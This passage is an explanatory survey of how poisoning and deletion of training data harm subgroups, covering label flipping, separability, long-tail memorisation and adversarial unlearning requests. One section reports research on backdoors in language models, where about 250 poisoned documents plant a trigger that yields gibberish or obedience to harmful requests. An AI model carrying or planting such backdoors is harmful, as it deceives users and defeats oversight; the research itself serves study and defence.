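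Kulkarni and colleagues call these attacks "undetectable", meaning that overall performance did not change noticeably. They measured the harm by comparing miss rates by age and sex on correct labels, which can also reveal it to the model's owner. But the owner might not have correct labels, because the attacker also flipped labels in the validation set. A missed case of pneumonia then counts as a correct "no finding". If the attacker flipped all of a group's positive labels, that group has no recorded pneumonia cases in the validation set, so the owner cannot calculate its miss rate.

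### Separability

As the spillover between neighbouring age groups suggested, the harm also depends on separability, or how easily a model can tell groups apart. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, studied this factor directly. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, give the current version of the argument, which starts from a standard rule of probability:

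$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label and $a$ the patient's group, and $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the patient belongs to group $a$ given the image. If the image reveals the group, the model can learn a separate rule for each group. If the image reveals nothing about the group, $p(a \mid x)$ is the group's share of the data, and the model applies the same weighted average of the groups' rules to everyone.

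When a model cannot easily distinguish a subgroup from everyone else (low separability), the harm from poisoning can be diluted or spread to everyone. Suppose 60% of images with a certain appearance have a positive label. An attacker mislabels a quarter of one group's positives, which lowers the figure to 45% for that group. If the model can identify the group, it predicts 45% for members and 60% for everyone else. With a threshold of 50%, it misses these cases only in the targeted group. If the model cannot identify the group, and the group makes up 30% of the data, it predicts 55.5% for everyone and the attack does no harm. If the group makes up 80%, the model predicts 48% for everyone and misses these cases in both groups.

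Jones and colleagues measured separability by training classifiers to predict the group from the image and calculating their AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random member of the group higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across 11 pairings of a data set with an attribute, the AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. They then mislabelled 25% of one group's positive images as negative and compared ten models trained on these labels with ten trained on the original ones. No pairing with an AUC below 0.9 had a significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

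In this comparison, separability varies along with dataset size and the share of positive labels. All the pairings above 0.9 come from two chest X-ray collections with at least 127,000 images each, while all those below come from skin and retina collections with at most about 16,000. Positive labels were also much more common in the X-ray collections. Based on the proportions Jones and colleagues list, mislabelling 25% of positives changed about 16% to 24% of the targeted group's labels in the X-ray collections, but only about 3% to 8% in the others. The X-ray models would probably lose more accuracy even if separability were equal.

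Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoided most of this problem by using a single collection of about 192,000 mammograms. Their model classified breast tissue as dense or not dense. They defined three subgroups by scanner manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly, and three more by random assignment, which it could not identify at all. In one subgroup at a time, they mislabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as not dense.

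They set the model's threshold so that it would wrongly call 10% of non-dense validation images dense, using validation labels that were either correct or had the same errors as the training set. The table gives the share of truly dense images in the mislabelled subgroup that the model recognised as dense.

| Mislabelled subgroup | Share of images | All labels correct | Errors in training labels only | Errors in training and validation labels |
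|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

When the validation labels were correct, the false training labels caused serious harm only in the two small, separable subgroups. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the network gave lower scores to dense images from the mislabelled scanner, while the threshold still suited the Hologic majority. When Hologic was the mislabelled subgroup, most images in the data set got lower scores, so a threshold chosen with correct labels could be lower to compensate.

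Errors in the validation labels prevented this correction. When Hologic was the mislabelled subgroup, about 19% of the images labelled "not dense" were really dense, going by the collection's image counts. A model that recognised all of them would have had an apparent false positive rate of at least 19%. Keeping that rate at 10% required a threshold high enough to reject about half of them. The same threshold applied to the other scanners, where the share of dense images recognised fell to 82.8% for GE and 84.4% for Fujifilm.

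Something similar may explain part of the harm to men and women in the chest X-ray study, since each sex made up about half the data and the validation labels were also false. Kulkarni and colleagues found that flipping up to 75% of women's positive labels significantly raised their miss rate but did not significantly change their AUC for pneumonia. The model could apparently still rank women with pneumonia above women without it, but more of the women with pneumonia fell below the threshold.

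False labels can also make groups easier to separate. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline faces in photographs and shrank the correct outlines for a growing share of the women. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the distance between the average representations of men and women grew from 7.54 to 19.04. If a group is at least partly recognisable at the start, systematic errors in its labels push the network to distinguish it more sharply.

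Removing information about a group from the representations might therefore protect it. Jones and Glocker prove that when the model's future cases resemble its training data, such removal either has no effect or discards something useful. A poisoned training set does not resemble the cases that follow, so the proof does not rule out a benefit here. Results so far are mixed. When Parikh and colleagues shrank half the women's outlines, three removal methods left the accuracy gap between men and women unchanged or slightly wider. On images of skin lesions, the same methods narrowed the gap between darker and lighter skin from 19.6 points to between 13 and 14, but lowered average accuracy by up to 2 points.

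### The number of poisoned examples or their share

Most subgroup experiments set the amount of poison relative to the size of the subgroup. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that for backdoors in language models, the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Inserting 100 poisoned documents was not enough to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 250 was enough for every model, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

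Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a language model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

No one appears to have shown anything comparable for harm to a subgroup. A test would have to keep the number of poisoned examples fixed while the training set, and the subgroup within it, grew. There is reason to expect a different result. Clean text hardly ever contains an artificial trigger phrase, so adding more of it provides almost no examples that contradict the backdoor. But a larger sample of the population normally includes more correctly labelled members of the subgroup. If the model predicts the subgroup's majority label, the number of false labels needed to change that prediction grows in proportion to the number of correct ones.

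The number of poisoned documents needed may not be constant for every backdoor either. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that when poisoned text made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the training data, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the final stage of training. In a data set of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the lower rate would be about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The experiments used one training run per setting, so the figures could vary by chance.

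In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) nevertheless apply the finding to demographic groups. They describe a hypothetical case in which a hospital insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and the model then misses early lung cancers in particular demographic groups. They say the case reflects demonstrated vulnerabilities, but the experiments they cite to support such a small number concern backdoors.

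Whether 250 images would be enough probably depends more on how many correctly labelled cancers the targeted group has than on the total of a million images. The false labels would outnumber the correct ones if the group had 200 correctly labelled cancers, but would be outnumbered 40 to 1 if it had 10,000.

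## What a model loses when a subgroup's examples are removed

Removing part of a subgroup's training data has two effects. The model has fewer examples from which to learn the subgroup's own pattern, and everyone else's examples carry more weight, because training minimises an average. If a subgroup makes up a share $s$ of the training set and loses a fraction $r$ of its examples, its new share is

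$$\frac{s(1-r)}{1-sr}$$

A subgroup that starts at 20% and loses half its examples ends up at about 11%.

Removing some of a subgroup's examples can harm it even when the remaining examples still show its pattern clearly. For example, a lender might have data on two groups. People in group a repay if their income is above 50, while people in group b, who have lower living costs, repay if it is above 30. Between 30 and 50, the training set contains 100 people from group a, who all defaulted, and 120 from group b, who all repaid. A model that uses only income approves everyone in this band because more people in it repaid than defaulted. If an attacker removes 21 of the group b examples, the 100 defaults outnumber the 99 remaining repayments, so the model rejects everyone in the band, including all the group b applicants who would repay.

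If the model's inputs also include each applicant's group, it can set a separate cut-off for each group, and losing 21 examples does no harm. Removing examples does harm only when too few remain to locate group b's cut-off. If the only two left are a defaulter with an income of 20 and a repayer with an income of 60, the cut-off could be anywhere between those incomes.

### Rare cases and the long tail

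Losing a few examples matters most for cases that were already rare. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class of data as a mixture of many small subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species, from different angles, close up or against the sky. The subpopulations need not match any category that people would name. A few are common and most are rare, but together the rare ones make up a considerable share of all cases, a pattern called a long tail. Feldman focuses on the setting where a learner cannot predict well on many of these subpopulations until it has seen at least one example from each.

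Chance alone leaves many rare subpopulations out of a training set. A subpopulation with frequency $p$ is missing from $n$ random examples with probability $(1-p)^n$, or about 37% when $p = 1/n$. It appears exactly once with about the same probability, in which case deleting that example removes all direct evidence about it.

The effect on overall accuracy is tiny. Write $\alpha$ for a subpopulation's unknown frequency and $\mathbf{E}$ for an average over the frequencies it might have. The expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once is

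$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbf{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbf{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Feldman calculates the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has only one training example, assuming $n = 50{,}000$ examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the frequency of the $i$-th most common is proportional to $1/i$. The result is about $0.47/n$, or roughly 1 in 100,000, so getting one such subpopulation wrong adds about a thousandth of a percentage point to the overall error. However, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and a learner that fit none of them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

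Fitting these examples usually requires memorising their labels. Feldman defines the memorisation of an example $(x_i, y_i)$ as

$$\Pr(f(x_i)=y_i) - \Pr(f_{-i}(x_i)=y_i)$$

where $f_{-i}$ is a model trained without that example and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. A lone example might come from a subpopulation that will turn up again, or it might be a freak or a labelling mistake. Nothing in the data distinguishes these possibilities, so the learner has to memorise useless examples along with useful ones. Anyone cleaning the data faces the same problem.

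Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of image collections. For each training image, they compared the networks trained with it and without it. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs in which including a memorised image in training raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended that strongly on only one training image.

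Feldman and Zhang then removed every training image in these pairs, which made up at most 2% of the training set. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, while accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Almost all the extra errors were on those images. Because they were selected for their dependence on the removed images, this 27-point fall is weak evidence of the likely damage to a subgroup chosen in advance. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which CIFAR-100 contains in large numbers. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of these were unrelated photographs of similar subjects.

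According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), studies of text also support the theory, but it is unclear how far the formal results extend to typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If so, deleting an unusual example could cause errors outside its own subpopulation.

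### Error as a function of subgroup size

Most demographic groups have far more than one training example, so what matters is how quickly errors rise as the number falls. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the loss on subgroup $g$ as

$$\text{loss}_g \approx A_g\, n_g^{-p_g} + B_g\, n^{-q_g} + \delta_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the subgroup and $n$ is the total number. The first term is the part of the loss that only the subgroup's own examples can reduce, the second is the part that examples from any group can reduce, and $\delta_g$ is the part that more data cannot reduce. The second term disappears if a developer trains a separate model for each group, and the first disappears if group membership has no bearing on the task. Most cases lie in between. For example, two groups might share the same relationship between income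 and repayment but have different baselines. Everyone's data then help to estimate the relationship, but only a group's own data help to estimate its baseline.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five data sets by training models on many subsets of different sizes. In one task, a network classified photographs by whether their subject moves by air or by land. The fitted exponent for animals was 0.47, and adding photographs of vehicles did almost nothing to reduce the error on animals. Keeping only a tenth of the animal photographs would therefore roughly triple that error. For women in the UCI Adult census data set, the exponent was 0.018, so the same cut would raise the first term by only 4%.

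For that test, Rolf and colleagues left out the features that directly reveal a person's sex. When they included group attributes as features, the errors of groups with little data could rise more steeply, as the lending example would suggest. A model that can treat a group separately has to learn some rules from that group's examples alone. The fitted numbers are rough, and Rolf and colleagues caution against taking them literally. The formula applies only above a minimum group size, which ranged from 50 to 2,500 examples in their fits, so it cannot predict the effect of removing a group entirely.

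If $A_g$ and the exponent $p$ are the same for every group, the formula implies that deleting an example from a small group harms overall accuracy more than deleting one from a large group. If a group makes up a share $\gamma_g$ of both the population and the training set, removing one of its examples raises the population's average loss by an amount proportional to $\gamma_g \times n_g^{-(p+1)}$, and therefore to $\gamma_g^{-p}$. With $p = 0.5$ and groups of 10% and 90%, removing an example from the smaller group raises the average loss three times as much. Rolf and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the training set that minimizes the population's average loss over-represents small groups.

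The model's owner might still not notice the loss. When Rolf and colleagues varied each group's share of the training set but kept its total size constant, overall error hardly changed across the middle of the range, even though individual groups' errors could change considerably. In the air-or-land task, overall error rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. Giving more weight to the remaining examples of a very small group helped in the image tasks, but a training set with a better mix of groups helped more.

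The formula also assumes that more data never hurt, which another experiment by Rolf and colleagues contradicts. The ISIC collection of skin images combines several studies. They withheld one study at a time, retrained the model and tested it on all of the studies. Withholding a study generally made the model worse on that study's own images. But withholding the largest study, SONIC, raised the model's AUC on images from the other studies from .890 to .905. SONIC's images, which made up 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, were all benign, and Rolf and colleagues suggest that the improvement came partly from the change in the proportion of malignant images.

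### When a subgroup's share makes a difference

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) first trained models on random samples of several data sets. They then fine-tuned each model on 11 new training sets of equal size, in which one subgroup's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Examples from the other subgroup replaced every example removed, so this design isolates the effect of composition.

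They fitted a straight line to each subgroup's accuracy against its share of the training set. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means the line rises 14 percentage points as the subgroup goes from none of the training set to all of it. The table gives slopes in percentage points, averaged over the two subgroups in each pair. "Last layer" means fine-tuning changed only the network's final layer.

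| Task | Subgroups | Last layer | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs (X-rays) | Patients under and over 60 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| | Women and men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| | Front and side views | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Malignant skin lesions | Patients under and over 50 | −1.1 | 4.9 |
| | Women and men | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| | Two sets of image sources | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| | Random split | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Toxic comments | With and without mention of race | 0.4 | 3.7 |
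| | With and without mention of sexual orientation | 0.0 | 9.4 |

The X-ray model performed about equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one set of sources when its fine-tuning data included no images from those sources. Splitting the skin images at random should have no effect, but it produced a slope of −1.0, so differences of about a point in that data set may mean nothing.

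A share of 0% means the subgroup was absent only from fine-tuning, because the initial training included a random sample of everyone. For the X-ray model, that first sample contained 33,237 images, more than the 22,353 used for fine-tuning. The result for age therefore does not show that older patients could be left out of training altogether. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch on the different mixtures, the effects on loss were about ten times as large as when they retrained only the last layer.

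They tested three common explanations for the differences: how rare a subgroup was in the initial data, how badly the first model performed on it, and how unbalanced its labels were. None predicted sensitivity consistently across data sets. They propose that a subgroup's share of the training data matters if the network represents its members differently from other examples with the same label. In a test with coloured images of handwritten digits, a network had to tell odd digits from even ones. Removing all the red digits hardly affected accuracy on red ones, but removing the digits below 5 caused a sharp fall in accuracy on those digits. The network represented red and green digits similarly, but low and high digits differently.

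### A bound on the effect of removal

Alloula and colleagues also prove a theorem that limits how far a change in a subgroup's share can affect its accuracy. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on this distance between the two groups' representations, comparing only people with the same label. For any two classifiers that use these representations,

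$$|\text{Acc}_1(a) - \text{Acc}_2(a)| \le 2\varepsilon + |\text{Acc}_1 - \text{Acc}_2|$$

$\text{Acc}(a)$ is a classifier's accuracy on group $a$ and $\text{Acc}$ is its accuracy on everyone, with positive and negative examples weighted equally as classes in both. The proof uses the fact that a classifier gets a positive example right when the example's representation falls in the region the classifier labels positive. The probability of this for one group is within $\varepsilon$ of the probability for both groups combined, and the same holds for negative examples. So $\text{Acc}(a)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\text{Acc}$ for each classifier. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.03 and two classifiers differ by one percentage point overall, they can differ by at most seven points on the group.

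The theorem assumes a task with two labels, a fixed test population, and two training sets that differ only in each group's share of the examples. It also assumes a fixed representation, so fine-tuning changes only the final classifier, and the theorem does not cover examples removed before the network learned its representations. It guarantees little if removal changes overall accuracy, but overall accuracy barely changed in the experiments with real data.

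Although a small distance rules out a large effect, a large distance does not guarantee one. In the lending example, some group b repayers have incomes between 30 and 50, but no group a repayers do. The distance between the two groups' repayers can therefore be large even if income is a poor predictor of an applicant's group. Jones and colleagues' measure of separability would not detect this, because it tests how well a classifier can identify the group across all people rather than among those who share a label.

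In practice, the distance is hard to estimate. Alloula and colleagues calculate it separately for each number in the representation and average the results, which can miss differences in how the numbers combine. Small samples also make the estimate too high. Even for randomly split skin images, it was above 0.25, which would allow a change of more than 50 points.

The experimental evidence goes somewhat further than the theorem. Estimated distance correlated with sensitivity in all three real data sets, including when Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch. But in the comments data, the first model's accuracy and the balance of labels also correlated strongly with sensitivity, so distance may not be the only cause there. In another experiment, they trained X-ray models to represent the groups more similarly. The average slope for five pairs of subgroups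 fell from 1 percentage point to 0, but overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%.

Removal is therefore most likely to cause systematic underperformance when a subgroup's cases look different from other cases with the same label, few of its examples remain and the model has had no earlier training. The last examples removed also tend to matter most. Loss changed about twice as steeply when a subgroup's share was below 10% or above 90% as it did over the whole range. Removal is unlikely to do much harm when the model can learn the same pattern from other people's examples, as it apparently did for older patients from younger patients' X-rays.

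### Removing hard or positive cases

The experiments on subgroup shares drew each group's examples at random, and Rolf and colleagues' formula counts examples regardless of their content. Removing only certain kinds of examples can do more damage with the same number of deletions. In the earlier subgroup with 80 positives and 20 negatives, deleting 61 positives reverses the majority label. Deleting 61 at random would leave about 31 positives and 8 negatives, and the prediction would stay the same.

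Feldman and Zhang compared removing hard cases with removing random images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. About 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing an equal number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest because accuracy is averaged over all test images. The CIFAR-100 experiment shows that such a loss can fall heavily on a few of them.

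Removing the hardest training examples can also remove most of the positive ones. *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) ranked examples by how far a model's predictions were from their labels, then deleted the hardest first. Deleting up to 25% of the examples this way had about the same effect as deleting them at random. Beyond that, most of the sexist examples were gone and performance fell, because the model had too few left to learn the boundary between sexist and non-sexist examples.

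Some positive cases matter because they contradict a misleading pattern in the training data. In the skin images used in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues, 2023), bandages originally appeared only beside benign lesions. The researchers digitally added bandages to some malignant lesions but kept such images rare in the training data. An ordinary network correctly classified 55.6% of malignant lesions with bandages, compared with an average accuracy of 80.3% across subgroups. They did not test deletion, but the result suggests that removing a few such counterexamples could leave a model relying on bandages as a sign that a lesion is benign.

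Counting a demographic group's examples would not reveal this kind of loss. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex even after the data were rebalanced by sex. Researchers later found that chest drains and heart-monitor wires appeared in different proportions of men's and women's images, and that the model had used them as clues to disease. When they balanced the test images for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes. Deleting one sex's images of disease without a drain could strengthen the misleading clue while hardly changing that sex's share of the data. These studies show how selective removal works, but none removed only the hard or positive cases of one demographic group, so they don't measure how much that would harm the group.

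### Removal without an attacker

Developers routinely delete training data, usually to improve its quality. Language-model developers, for example, filter web pages to remove abuse, spam and poor writing. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how such filters affect African American Language, a dialect also called African American Vernacular English, in *Data Caricatures*. They ran an automatic dialect classifier on C4, a large collection of web text, with and without the blocklist that removes pages containing certain words.

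| Documents in C4 | Before the blocklist | After the blocklist | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as African American Language | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality, and most were more likely to keep text in White Mainstream English than in African American Language. The difference was clearest for social media posts and song lyrics. The blocklist also changed which parts of the dialect remained. Omitting "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the dialect's most common grammatical feature before filtering but was far less common afterwards. Deas and colleagues suggest that filtering may therefore affect speakers differently by region and class.

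The document counts are imprecise. Native speakers checked a sample and found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts the classifier had selected. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names, and removing them does little harm. Deas and colleagues also judge that more than a quarter of the dialect texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a language model to reproduce and may reinforce stereotypes. They did not train models with and without the filters, so the filters' effect on a model's errors is unknown.

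Filters do not always remove what their developers intend. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested a quality filter that removed 45% of all sentences but only 30.7% of those that other filters had classified as harmful.

Removing errors from a dataset can disproportionately remove rare cases because, as Feldman explains, a single unusual example looks much like a mistake. *Conformal-in-the-Loop for Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data* (2024) tested a method that removes examples about which the model is too uncertain. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the best setting removed about 1% of the data, while the worst almost completely removed eight classes, including riders, bicycles and buses. These are classes of object, but a demographic group whose examples are unusual could lose them in the same way. Defences that remove outliers to stop poisoning carry the same risk.

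Developers also prune data to save computing time, keeping only the examples that seem most informative. *DRoP* (2024) found that pruning methods often widen the differences in accuracy between classes, even when average accuracy stays high. Its own method gives each class a quota based on the class's error rate and deletes examples at random within the class, which gave the best balance between average and worst-class accuracy. *RCAP* (2026) reports that newer leading methods that prune repeatedly during training still do not account for accuracy on the worst-off group.

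Opt-outs can also remove data unevenly, because people who distrust an institution or have more to fear from disclosure may be more likely to withdraw. The filter studies cannot show how large this effect is. In an invented example, a hospital has records of 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them from a minority, and 60 of those 1,000 have a stigmatised disease. If 5% of the majority and 40% of the minority opt out, the minority's share of the data falls from 10% to 6.6%. If those who opt out include 80% of the minority patients with the disease, the hospital still has 9,150 records, but only 12 are from minority patients with the disease.

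## Choosing which examples to delete

People can opt out before a model is trained, or request deletion of their records afterwards. Deletion requests give outsiders a way to change a model that is already in use. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (Oesterling, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites two laws that grant a right to deletion, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act. An attacker could use these laws to remove examples without breaking into any system, if the attacker supplied the examples or can persuade the people who did to request deletion.

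### Retraining and approximate unlearning

The model's owner can honour a request to delete records by removing them and retraining from scratch. This completely removes the records' influence, but retraining a large model for every request takes too much computation. A method called SISA divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. The owner then has to retrain only the models whose shards contained the deleted records.

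Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. One method shifts the parameters by the influence estimate for removing the deleted examples. Another needs less computation because it replaces the factor $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}$ in that estimate with a small fixed step size. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) consider current unlearning methods unsuitable for large-scale use in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, so attacks that exploit these methods are still mostly a future risk.

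When the owner retrains the model, an attacker can only take information away, but an approximate update can also do damage through its own errors. In *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025) deleted 25 training images of a single handwritten digit. Retraining lowered accuracy only from 99.0% to 98.9%, while two approximate methods lowered it to about 84% and 90%. If a model gets worse after an approximate update, the deleted examples may therefore not have been important.

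### Random deletions from one group

Deletion requests can come mostly from one group even without an attacker. In 2023, Zhao, Qian and colleagues illustrated the possible effect in *Static and Sequential Malicious Attacks in the Context of Selective Forgetting*, using COMPAS, a data set on rearrests in Florida. They randomly deleted up to half of the white defendants, who were the minority in their version of the data. The gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds between Black and white defendants both widened. The illustration includes only the size of the gaps, so it's unclear which group the change harmed.

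Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, found a much weaker effect. They deleted half of either the advantaged or the disadvantaged group from COMPAS, UCI Adult and a data set of bank customers, and retrained a small neural network. Its fairness changed only slightly on four measures, and its accuracy by less than 5%. This fits the experiments on subgroup shares, where a group's share often mattered little if the model could learn the same pattern from everyone else.

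The unlearning method can also affect how equally a model treats different groups. Zhang and colleagues tested SISA with an arrangement meant to reduce retraining, which concentrated the group likely to request deletion in a few shards. This arrangement gave the two groups the most nearly equal rates of favourable decisions in nine of ten tests.

When Oesterling and colleagues deleted minority records from UCI Adult, the equalized-odds gap of ordinarily trained models shrank, perhaps because some of the deleted records were outliers. The minority made up 10% of the data, so the largest deletion removed the entire group, and the model's performance dropped sharply. Oesterling and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which deletions make a model worse for a group, which leads more of its members to request deletion.

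Deletion has wider effects when the data includes connections between people. A graph neural network predicts an outcome for each person from that person's own features and those of their contacts, so deleting one person also removes information about their contacts. In *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing*, Liu, Poduval and colleagues (2025) report that deletions from the disadvantaged group add more bias than deletions from the advantaged one. But their measurements vary widely. On one credit data set, the demographic parity gap was 11.5 points before any deletion. After they deleted 20% of the people and connections and retrained the model, the gap averaged 21.3 points over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 22.5.

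### How far deletions can move a model

An attacker would choose which examples to delete rather than leave it to chance. Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how far any choice can move a retrained model's parameters. They assume that the loss on each example is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move. They also assume that it is $M$-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as a parabola with second derivative $M$. If the attacker deletes a set $D_f$ from a training set $D$ of $N$ examples, then

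$$\|\theta^*_D - \theta^*_{D \setminus D_f}\|_2 \le \frac{2L|D_f|}{MN}$$

where $\theta^*_D$ and $\theta^*_{D \setminus D_f}$ are the best-fitting parameters before and after the deletion.

To see why, let $d$ be the distance between the old and new parameters. The old parameters minimise the total loss over all $N$ examples, so moving to the new ones raises that total by at least $\frac{1}{2}MNd^2$. The new parameters fit the remaining examples at least as well as the old ones did, so the whole increase must come from the deleted examples. Their combined loss can rise by at most $L|D_f|d$. Therefore $\frac{1}{2}MNd^2 \le L|D_f|d$, and dividing by $\frac{1}{2}MNd$ gives the bound.

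The bound can be loose. In the earlier subgroup with 80 positives and 20 negatives, the model was a single number between 0 and 1, fitted with squared loss, so $L$ and $M$ are both 1. Deleting 61 positives moves that number by 0.31, but the bound allows 1.22. The bound also does not directly limit errors, since a small shift can change many decisions near the boundary. It does not apply to neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Even for simpler models, the parameters must stay within a limited range, because a strongly convex loss gets steeper without limit.

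### Searching for the most harmful requests

Zhao and colleagues give each example a weight, which is 1 if the attacker deletes it and 0 if not, and then let the weights take any value in between. An approximate unlearning update changes smoothly with these weights, so the attacker can use gradients to adjust them towards a more harmful set instead of testing every possible set. The attacker then requests deletion of the examples whose weights are at least 0.5.

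In one test, the attacker tried to make an image classifier give a chosen wrong label to a CIFAR-10 test image. With the kind of approximate update that needs less computation, optimised deletions succeeded in 80% of attempts and random ones in 8%. With SISA, which retrains on the remaining data, the figures were 67% and 13%. Because the attack also worked against SISA, the errors of approximate unlearning cannot explain all of the damage.

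Zhao and colleagues then checked whether deletion requests that worked against one test example also worked against the examples most similar to it in the network's representations. In clusters of 50, the same requests succeeded against 85% of CIFAR-10 images and 100% of cases in a diabetes survey, so chosen deletions can harm a whole subgroup. But the requests also worked against many examples in randomly chosen groups, so the harm was not confined to the cluster.

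Another version of the attack alters other people's deletion requests as they arrive one by one. The attacker uses reinforcement learning to train a program that decides which requests to alter and how, to push the model toward a target model the attacker has chosen. The model moved steadily closer to this target over a sequence of 300 requests. The attacker needs access to the stream of requests, which an ordinary data subject doesn't have.

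### Widening a gap between groups of students

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining*, adapted the search to fairness. Their attacker chooses a set of records $D_u$ from the training set $D$ to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}(D \setminus D_u;\, \theta^u) - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(D \setminus D_u;\, \theta^u)$$

where $\theta^u$ is the model after unlearning $D_u$. Like the objective for injected examples, this weighs unfairness against accuracy. The first term compares the model's scores for students in different groups who had the same outcome, and the second is the ordinary training loss.

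As before, each record gets a weight between 0 and 1. The attacker starts from random weights, calculates the unlearned model they would produce, and adjusts the weights to raise the objective. The attacker makes four attempts of 30 such steps, each from new random weights, and keeps the best one.

Qian and colleagues tested the attack on three educational data sets. OULAD, from the Open University, has 21,562 students after cleaning, and the model predicts whether each will pass a course. The other two, Student Performance and xAPI-Edu-Data, have 649 and 480 students, and the models predict grades. The main tests compared male and female students and used the kind of approximate update that takes less computation.

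Qian and colleagues averaged the gaps in true and false positive rates and reported the increase in this average, apparently divided by its original value. For logistic regression on the Student Performance dataset, this ratio was about 2.1, compared with less than 0.1 for random deletions. A ratio of 2.1 would mean the gap grew from 3.6 points to about 11. The attack also worked with other unlearning methods, including SISA.

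They describe the effect on accuracy as minimal, but it varied between models. The table shows test accuracy before and after the attack.

| Data set | Logistic regression | Network with one hidden layer | Network with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD | 74.9% → 78.0% | 84.6% → 78.7% | 84.7% → 80.3% |
| Student Performance | 91.5% → 90.1% | 92.5% → 91.1% | 91.0% → 91.3% |
| xAPI-Edu-Data | 82.6% → 76.0% | 84.6% → 80.8% | 82.3% → 81.1% |

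Accuracy fell by more than three points in four of the nine cases, enough for an owner with a large test set to notice. The changes in the Student Performance results were small.

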